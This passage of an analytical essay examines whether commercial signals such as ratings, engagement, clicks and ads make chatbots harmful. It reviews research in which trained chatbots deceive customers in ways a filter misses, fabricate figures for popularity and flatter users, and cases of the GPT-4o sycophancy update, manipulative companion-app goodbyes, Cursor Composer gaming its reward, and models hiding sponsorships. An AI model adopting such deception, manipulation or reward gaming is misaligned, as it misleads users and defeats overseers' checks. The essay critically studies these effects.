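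The researchers also asked a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried guiding the filtering with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Another version used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

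The filter failed in two ways. In the conversations about destructive habits and politics, it caught most of the bad replies, but the chatbot learned from borderline ones that passed and went on to produce clearly harmful ones. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations. Instead, it learned to hide a broken booking tool by steering customers away from booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter missed much of this, although the researchers had instructed it to count hiding an error from the customer as deception. Customers might never suspect this kind of deception, whereas they would eventually discover an invented reservation.

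Harmful behaviour rose sharply not only in Llama but also in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers concede that some of the scenarios were unrealistic, since real booking tools don't always fail and people who take up a harmful habit don't always enjoy it. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and they don't estimate how often it would.

Simulated users also differ from real ones in that they rate every reply consistently. Real users seldom rate anything, and the few ratings from a vulnerable 2% might be too noisy to teach a chatbot much. However, a large company collects far more ratings than these experiments used. Williams and colleagues also point to a study from the same period with real evaluators, in which RLHF led models to win approval for wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

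### Competing for shoppers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model for popularity makes it less honest, even though livelier writing may be enough to gain an audience without deception. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each text, the models received a real product description, biography or article and instructions to stay faithful to it.

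For each source, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people picked the one they preferred. GPT-4o mini played all 20, using short biographies taken largely from fiction, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

The researchers used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the version that most of the audience had chosen. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each person had said about the two versions:

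loss = −log P(winning text) − λ · (sum over the audience of log P(that person's comments))

The winning text and each person's comments had equal weight (λ = 1). Training was a single pass through 1,024 sources per market, which is very little by commercial standards.

El and Zou then matched each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources, and a larger model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for problems. In the table, a gain of +6 means the trained model won 56% of the audience's choices. The table's percentages are the shares of texts with a problem before and after training.

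| Model and method | Sales: gain | Misleading pitches | Elections: gain | Invented figures | Social media: gain | Invented figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | +2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | +5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | +3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | +7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | +4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% |
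| Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also became more common, rising from 27% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts became slightly more common but stayed below 2% for both models. In 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original, the harmful behavior was more common after training. In the other two, invented figures became less common in Llama's social media posts, even though the posts became more popular.

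El and Zou's abstract makes the increases in harmful behavior look larger, relative to the gains, than their results show. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from the same model and method. The gains are also percentage points of wins, not extra sales, because each simulated shopper had to buy one of the two products and total sales couldn't rise.

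### How much of this is dishonesty?

Large relative increases can come from very few texts. Qwen's rate of misleading pitches rose 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, but that is only about five more pitches out of 1,024. By a rough test that treats the texts as independent, chance would often produce a difference that large. By the same test, only Qwen's two increases on social media, from about 17 posts to 41 and 49, are clearly too large to be chance. The other increases are more convincing together than individually, but they aren't 20 separate pieces of evidence, because several share the same starting model and source material.

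The labels also cover more than deliberate falsehood. GPT-4o labeled a text disinformation if it contained any number that wasn't in the source. In one example, Qwen or Llama raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80, which is a serious error in a news report, but a harmless rounded figure would also count. The test for populism checked for phrases such as "take back", which many honest candidates use.

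People checked 20 examples in each of five problem categories. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 examples in each of four categories and on 16 in the fifth, unsafe encouragement. GPT-4o had marked half of the examples as clean. Ten clean examples per category are too few to detect a 1% error rate, which would matter when GPT-4o flags only 1–2% of pitches.

El and Zou describe the pattern as success "achieved at the cost of alignment", but little of the success can have come from the texts that GPT-4o flagged. With text feedback, the share of Qwen's social media posts with invented figures rose by 3.1 percentage points. Even if the audience had always preferred those extra posts, they would account for only about 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain in win rate. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 points of a 5.9-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot, the dishonesty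 seems to have been mostly a by-product, and the audience mostly responded to something else, such as livelier writing.

This makes a comparison with a neutral reward important. A control could train the same models on versions picked at random, or on those a reader found clearest, and then count the problems. El and Zou report no such control. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research showing that further training can weaken a model's safety habits even when nobody intends it, so part of the increase may come from retraining itself. Models also make false claims in commercial settings without being trained on commercial rewards. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classifies 12.6% of 2,583 emails between trading AI agents as misaligned, in a simulation not designed to provoke bad behaviour.

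### Changing the audience

El and Zou repeated their experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models beat their originals in all 12 contests, mostly by more than before, but harmful behavior now increased in only 13 of the 20 comparisons. The gain in popularity therefore carried over to the new audience much more reliably than most of the harms did. Misleading pitches and populist language increased again for both models, while invented figures in election statements did not change on average and encouragement of dangerous acts fell by 5.7%.

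They also tested one of the trained models on real people. Using 49 pairs of sales pitches, 38 participants chose which pitch in a pair would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the same share as the simulated audience. El and Zou calculate that chance would produce a result this far from 50% less than once in 5,000 tries. This calculation somewhat overstates the certainty of the result, because each participant made about 24 choices and these are unlikely to be independent.

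The participants saw only the pitches, not the original product descriptions, so they couldn't have noticed an invented feature. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches from the trained model would have been misleading. The test shows that a simulated audience can predict what people find persuasive, but not whether training on real customers would produce as much misrepresentation. El and Zou acknowledge that it might not, since real people have outside knowledge and can punish a false claim. The AdLlama study used real clicks but has no published measure of truthfulness.

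### Direction, size and generality

Training led to harm more consistently when the reward favoured harm more strongly. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, gameable users gave harmful replies their best ratings, and the chatbot shifted towards those replies quickly and in every kind of conversation. In El and Zou's experiments, the audience wanted an appealing text and had no source to check it against, so honesty was not rewarded, and lying was rewarded only when it made the text more appealing. The increases in harm were smaller there, and harm sometimes fell instead. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports that fabricated claims per game more than quadrupled when small Qwen models were rewarded for changing a simulated juror's mind.

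The experiments therefore support a conditional version of the third premise. If a signal rewards harmful outputs, training on it can move a model towards them, even after safety training and without anyone intending it. The experiments don't establish how much honesty is lost for a given gain in commercial success, because the size of the effect varied with the model, the training method and the audience, and in Williams and colleagues' scenarios the researchers chose how strongly to reward harmful behaviour.

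The results may not hold for the much larger models that companies now sell. The largest model in the chatbot experiments had 27 billion parameters. A more capable model might recognise a vulnerable user and refuse to exploit her, or it might exploit her in subtler ways. The results from three sizes of Gemma give no reason to expect that size alone solves the problem, but they cover only a small part of the range of model sizes.

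A developer's checks can also stop such training before it starts. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the service rejected their election data as unsafe but accepted their sales and social media data.

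## What deployed products show

The training experiments left out most of the things that can change or block a reward's effect before a model reaches customers, such as the other rewards used in training, safety tests, and managers' decisions about whether to release the model. The fourth premise is that the effect of a commercial reward survives all of these. Testing it requires examining products in use and working out why they behave as they do, which is harder than finding a product that behaves badly.

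### When a commercial signal is to blame

Suppose a company trains its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, and the chatbot flatters the woman with the bakery plan. The ratings may be responsible. But the pretraining text also contains plenty of encouraging friends, the contractors may have liked cheerful replies, and the developer may have written "be supportive" into the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. To attribute the flattery to the ratings, an investigator needs four findings:

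1. The company used the signal, either in training or to choose between models.
2. The behaviour then changed in the direction that the signal favours.
3. The behaviour changes back when the company removes the signal and leaves everything else alone.
4. Nothing else that changed at the same time explains it.

One experiment could settle the last three. The company would train two models from the same starting point, one with the signal and one without, and assign each to a random half of its users. Meta's test of AdLlama came close to this, but it measured clicks. A similar test that measured flattery or well-being would settle most of the fourth premise for that product.

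A behaviour can meet all four conditions and still be harmless or even welcome, so whether it works against users has to be measured separately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The case with the fullest public record is the update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users. To build an update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines the promising ones. This update combined a reward based on users' ratings with changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and to how recent its data was. Nobody disputes that OpenAI used this reward, because the company acknowledges it.

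*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers made many candidates and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a candidate called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily.

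OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but worried more about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had a warning and released the model because the test users liked it. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

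HH reached all users on Friday 25 April. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, including replies that fuelled anger or urged people to act on impulse. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

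OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI was more tentative. It wrote that the combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

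Changes that pass their own tests can fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.20 below an honest one, while users' ratings score it 0.25 above. Adding the ratings at half weight gives the flattering reply an extra 0.125, leaving it 0.075 behind. Suppose the other changes, on their own, would halve the main reward's penalty for flattery to 0.10, so the honest reply would still score higher. With the ratings and the other changes combined, the flattering reply leads by 0.025 and training moves towards it. Removing either the ratings or the other changes would fix the problem, so either can correctly be blamed.

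The rollback removed the whole update, so it can't separate the effects of the individual changes. It shows that something in the update increased the flattery, which falls short of the third finding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its published account, OpenAI says only that each of the changes may have played a part. The company could settle the matter by training the same update without the ratings and measuring how often the model flatters people.

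The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. GG came before the additional reward, so the reward can't be the only source of the problem. User ratings may still have contributed to GG's sycophancy, because OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a regular part of how it teaches its models, and earlier versions may have learned from the same ratings in some other way.

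The timing also limits how much harm one can attribute to HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporting covered a whole spring and summer, but HH was the general default for only a few days, so other versions must account for many of the cases. The cases also have no comparison group, and some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway.

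The evidence is much better on why OpenAI released HH than on what made it flattering. Test results favoured release, OpenAI's own experts had doubts, and by the company's account the reactions of test users decided the matter. A commercial signal therefore helped get HH released, whatever had made it flattering. This supports the fourth premise for this update, although public complaints then stopped the update when the company's checks had not. The complaints worked because the flattery was absurd. GG, whose flattery was less conspicuous, went back into service.

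### What OpenAI says it measures

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, says the company cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI also pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. This is the revealed-preference argument that commercial objectives and human values are compatible.

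Press reports about OpenAI's internal targets are broadly consistent with this statement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, and that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. In October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and complained that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users, which is a count of return visits, by 5% by the end of the year.

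It is less clear that return visits show usefulness. If the employees' account is right, HH ranked first on OpenAI's preferred measure because it brought people back more often than the other candidates, but OpenAI had to withdraw it for telling people what they wanted to hear. This is one case, and nobody has published how much more often people returned to HH.

Whether a company counts users daily or monthly also matters. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain her blood test, gets a clear answer and comes back three months later with another test is a satisfied customer, but she is missing from the daily count for nearly all of those three months. Someone who talks to it every night about the same quarrel is counted every day. A target for monthly users would treat these two people much more equally than a target for daily users.

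OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so the finding doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. It is still a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign that someone is doing well.

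After the rollback, OpenAI said it was changing its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not say how it measures that satisfaction, or whether return visits count toward any reward.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta has published far more about its AI characters, which users can create themselves. Nie and colleagues define their goal as raising engagement, and describe 15 versions of the underlying model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

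The main part of the reward comes from a model trained on the choices of paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies partly by how engaging they were. Their judgements therefore largely favoured the same thing as the commercial signals. The other parts come from smaller models, trained on records of real use, that predict particular user reactions. One, p(continue), gives the probability that the user will write back within ten minutes. Others predict a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" emoji or a written comment.

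In the A/B tests, "breadth" is the average share of days in the test week on which people used the characters, and "depth" is the total amount of use among those who used them. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight released versions raised both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Their detailed results, shown in the table, are slightly more mixed. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from zero, and the last column shows how often the reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's.

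| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model prefers new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 54% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 64% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 67% |
| 12 (November) | +0.1%* | −2.9% | 71% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 59% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 56% |

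Six versions improved on both measures, and for four of them both gains were clearly larger than chance. Version 12 shows overoptimisation in a product with millions of users. The reward model rated it higher than any other version, but people used it less. A second comparison, on conversations from inside the company, had already indicated a problem, because the reward model preferred the new version only 44% of the time. Meta's engineers concluded that the reward model's preference rate for a new version should stay below 65%. That limit is a rough guide at best, since version 14 exceeded it and had the largest gain in breadth.

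The A/B test caught this failure because engagement fell. If a version had raised engagement by making people more dependent on their characters, the same test would have recorded a success.

The engineers also found why user reactions make a poor direct reward. People often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions. They also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where replies are full of thanks and good wishes. Nie and colleagues say that this reproduces the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. For these reasons, and because of version 12, the engineers used the predictions only to help select training examples, not in reinforcement learning. Two companies with different products have reported that a thumbs-up reward tends to favour flattery, so the explanation for GPT-4o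 is more credible than if it rested on OpenAI's account alone.

The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and the share free of preachiness rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11. Characters violated their creators' instructions less often, with the rate falling from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Some other trends are hard to establish because the paper's text and results don't match. For example, the text describes a surge of emojis in versions 11 and 12, but the listed figures for those versions are lower than for most earlier ones.

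Making a chatbot less preachy improves it for someone who wants to banter with a pirate. But if a user tells her character that she has stopped taking her medication, a remark that a grader would mark as preachy might be useful. The published measures don't distinguish these cases, and they don't cover sycophancy, loneliness, dependence, sleep, or time spent with other people.

Nie and colleagues describe several safety precautions. Classifiers check new characters, user messages and replies, and a character that fails a required check never appears. A new model must pass automated tests and withstand attempts by staff to make it misbehave. The researchers say safety held up as engagement grew, but they report no rate of safety violations for the 15 versions, so outsiders can't check whether that rate rose or fell.

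Meta's case is strong on the first two findings in the four-part test and weak on the others. Random assignment makes it very likely that the new versions caused the extra use. But each version changed several things at once, some of which had little to do with rewards. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and that feature accounts for a 1.7% gain in breadth, the same gain as for the whole version. Meta also hasn't reported a version trained without p(continue) for comparison. The tests therefore show that a company can steadily raise engagement in a live product, but not what p(continue) contributed or whether users were better or worse off.

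### Saying goodbye to a companion

Outsiders have measured a harmful-looking behaviour in companion apps but don't know what produced it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. That moment matters commercially because the user is about to stop using the product.

The researchers had GPT-4o play a user of six popular apps for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and sorted the replies by hand. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving early, some claimed that the companion needed the user, and others used the promise of a secret or a photograph to tempt the user to stay. A few described the companion grabbing the user by the arm. These tactics appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie,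 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They never appeared in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which is marketed as a wellness companion and belongs to a public benefit corporation.

The tactics delay people's departure, at least for a minute or two. In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell message and received one of six replies. When the chatbot replied with a polite goodbye, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 more and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity, not enjoyment, explained this difference, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all the manipulative replies. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters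 repeated that they wanted to leave.

The participants were paid and had sent the farewell because they were instructed to, so the experiment provides little evidence of how long a real user would stay. It does identify a behaviour in which the commercial signal conflicts with the user's stated wish, because a message counter records irritated replies as engagement even when the user has said she wants to go.

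A longer-term commercial signal would discourage some of this. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people how likely they would be to stop using an app after seeing each goodbye. On a 100-point scale, the score was 46 for a neutral farewell, 74 for the arm-grabbing and 70 for "I exist solely for you". The promise of one more thing scored 43, no worse than neutral. A company that tracked cancellations would therefore have good reason to drop the clingy replies, but not the promise of one more thing, which kept people longest.

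None of this establishes that training on engagement produced the replies. The public doesn't know what most of these companies train on. Many of the characters are described as jealous lovers or needy friends, and a language model trained on a lot of romantic fiction can play those roles without a commercial reward in training. A company could also instruct a finished model to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues interpret the contrast with Flourish as evidence that a company's intentions shape its app's behaviour. That is plausible, but Flourish is a single app that differs from the rest in its purpose, prompts and possibly its model, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

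Chai's result is another reason for caution, because Chai is the only one of the five whose use of conversation length as a reward is well documented, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes. Chai may have changed its methods between 2023 and the audit, and the random choice of characters may have favoured it. Still, if rewarding longer conversations were the main cause, Chai's rate would probably be nearer the top. A better test would be to give the same character description to a model before and after engagement training, say goodbye to both versions a few hundred times, and compare the replies.

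### Code that programmers keep

Commercial signals can also serve users well in deployed products. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and its Tab feature suggests what a programmer will type next. She accepts a suggestion by pressing a key, or ignores it and types on. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company turned these decisions into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that she accepts, then

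average reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion when it is probably wrong. A reward that counted only acceptances would have taught it to make suggestions even then, because a bad suggestion would carry no penalty and might occasionally be accepted.

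The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The gain came from fewer interruptions. If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept 25 and ignore 54 instead of 75. The company was willing to show its product less often, which would have counted as a loss under a crude measure of engagement.

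Even in code completion, the details of the training signal matter. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work, so it added other targets, including how many of the accepted characters the programmer keeps.

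Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects reactions, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

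Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes during training. One involved tool calls, the formatted instructions it writes to read a file or run a command. The engineers had been discarding examples with malformed calls, so these calls were never penalized. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer could avoid a penalty by writing a malformed call, and it did so more often as training continued. The engineers fixed this by counting such examples as failures.

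In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so a bad edit lowered the score but a question to the user didn't. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, and the share of replies with an edit fell. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking another one. Jackson and colleagues say the behaviour stabilised after the engineers noticed the decline and changed the reward.

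Of these cases, the case of the clarifying questions comes closest to meeting the attribution test. The reward was in use, the behaviour shifted in the direction the reward favoured, and changing the reward stopped the shift. The company wrote the account itself and didn't report what else changed at the time. Even so, the case suggests that a flaw in a reward can affect paying customers in a live product, and that a company can fix the flaw quickly when it is looking for the problem.

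Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than on a benchmark, so each attempt to cheat the reward becomes a kind of bug report. This applies only to faults that users can see. If Composer writes code that works but exposes customers' passwords, the programmer may accept the code and keep it for months, and both the reward and the A/B test will count it as a success.

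### Sycophancy in late 2026

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and its later models appear considerably less sycophantic. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026. OpenAI also says that its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

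If 1% of replies failed and failures were independent, about 40% of conversations with 50 replies would contain at least one failure. In practice, failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so more users would see none and some would see several in a row.

Independent tests also found improvements. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce beliefs that might be delusional or to encourage unhealthy dependence. Digital Trends gives no figures for either result, so the evidence for the size of the improvement comes mainly from the company's own numbers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University. It found that GPT-5 was better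 at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

These improvements show that a company can greatly reduce such a conflict in a product it still sells. They don't show how much of the original problem came from the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI changed the model, its use of feedback and its safety tests, and also consulted 170 mental health professionals.

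The tests also concentrate on delusions, self-harm and dependence, where the harm is greatest and a bad reply is easiest to recognise. Milder flattery is much more common and harder to grade, because reasonable people can disagree about how discouraging the right answer should be. A model could pass all of these tests and still tell the bakery owner that her plan sounds wonderful, since she is neither deluded nor in danger.

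## Commercial goals given after training

A chatbot may push a product because it learned to in training or because somebody told it to afterwards. Suppose a woman planning to open a bakery asks the assistant on her bank's website for advice, and it recommends the bank's own business loan. She would see the same recommendation whether the bank had trained the assistant on records of which replies led to loan applications, or had bought access to an ordinary model and written "mention our business loan where relevant" in the system prompt.

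The remedies differ, however. The bank can delete a line from a prompt in a minute, and a regulator can ask to see it. Removing a tendency learned in training usually takes more training, as it would for Meta's AI characters. An investigator can check where the goal came from by running the same model without the instruction. If the pitch disappears, the prompt supplied the goal; otherwise it probably comes from training, though not necessarily from a commercial reward, because pretraining text contains plenty of advertising.

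Commercial goals set in training and those given in a prompt aren't fully separate, because a prompt works only on a model that has learned to follow prompts. Developers train models to do what business customers ask, which is much of what those customers pay for. Training also shapes which requests a model refuses. A company can pursue a commercial goal through the product around the model, without giving the model that goal, for example by placing an advertisement beneath the answer.

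### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI chose to place ads below ChatGPT's answers. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), the company promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that there would always be a way to avoid ads. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

The ads began in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit, labelled as sponsored and separate from the answer. OpenAI keeps ads away from health, mental health and politics, and from users it believes are under 18. People on the free plan can turn ads off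 if they accept fewer messages a day.

The programme has grown quickly. By 21 October 2026 it covered 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. In August, OpenAI said ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* gives ChatGPT's audience as 1.2 billion people a week. On those figures, ads earn roughly 83 cents per user a year, compared with $96 for a year of Go.

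Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned the week the ads began. In an essay for the New York Times, she wrote that she did not consider ads immoral and expected the first version to follow OpenAI's principles. She worried about later versions because the company was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and she feared that advertising based on what they had shared could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She cited Facebook as a precedent, since it once promised users a vote on policy changes and later abolished the votes.

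OpenAI replies that ads pay for free access. This argument has some force because only about 5% of users paid for ChatGPT, according to early 2025 estimates in The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. Hitzig accepts that AI is expensive to run and that most people can't afford the best subscriptions, which cost $200 or more a month. But she thinks there are other ways to keep access broad. Businesses that use AI to replace paid labour could pay a surcharge that funds free use, much as American telecom companies contribute to a fund for rural telephone service. If there are ads, a board that includes users' representatives could have binding authority over how the company uses conversations to target them. Alternatively, a cooperative with a legal duty to its members could control the data.

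The record since February doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI has added image ads, purchase data and, in a test with selected American advertisers, agents sponsored by businesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that it is also looking for ways to let companies reach users "in more native ways". OpenAI's stated rule about answers has not changed, and nobody has published evidence that OpenAI has broken it. The company also has a commercial reason to keep the rule, as long as users would notice if the answers were for sale.

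### How ad revenue could become a training signal

Under OpenAI's stated rules, ad revenue has no place in the objective of the model that writes the answers. Two things would have to change. The company would need records that link each answer to what the ad beneath it earned, and it would have to use those records in training or in choosing which model to release. The simplest version would add a term to the reward:

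reward = r(reply) + w · (expected ad revenue after the reply)

Here the objective weight, w, sets how much the revenue counts. Suppose a user asks why her three-year-old laptop has become slow. One reply explains how to stop unneeded programs from starting up, which costs nothing. Another says that laptops of that age often slow down and lists what to look for in a new one. Using invented numbers, say the first reply scores 0.80 for helpfulness and leads to 0.1 cents of ad revenue, while the second scores 0.70 and leads to 4 cents. If w is 0.03 for each cent earned, the totals are 0.803 and 0.820, and training moves the model towards telling people to replace their laptops.

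If revenue from earlier ads had shaped a model, its reply about a new laptop still needn't mention any brand, and the ad beneath it could still be labelled and separate. OpenAI could truthfully say that this ad had no effect on this answer. Comparing users who see ads with users who don't wouldn't reveal the influence if both groups talk to the same model. Another sentence in OpenAI's principles would rule out this influence by promising that answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you".

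Extending commercial signals from ads to a model's answers would be a management decision more than a research problem, because the technical obstacles are modest. Meta's AdLlama already uses clicks as a reward, and Asianet Newsable reports that businesses will be able to send purchase data to OpenAI's ad system. OpenAI says it uses ad performance to make ads more relevant, so a commercial signal already guides which ads it shows.

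Ads can also change the commercial value of existing signals, such as how often people return. Long chats with free users used to only cost OpenAI money, but each exchange can now carry an ad. If the company prefers models that bring people back more often, that preference now also favours ad revenue, even if revenue isn't part of the reward.

### Assistants told to favour a sponsor

Researchers have tested models with the sponsor named in the prompt, an arrangement OpenAI says it avoids. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. In the basic test, each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost roughly twice as much as the other.

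Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In other tests, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, or described serious money troubles to an assistant that was supposed to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The ranges in the table cover richer and poorer users, and replies with and without a reasoning step.

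| Model | Recommends the dearer sponsored flight | Brings up a sponsored flight unasked | Doesn't disclose the sponsorship when it does | Suggests a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

(For Claude's second figure, the text of the paper gives 28–50% instead.)

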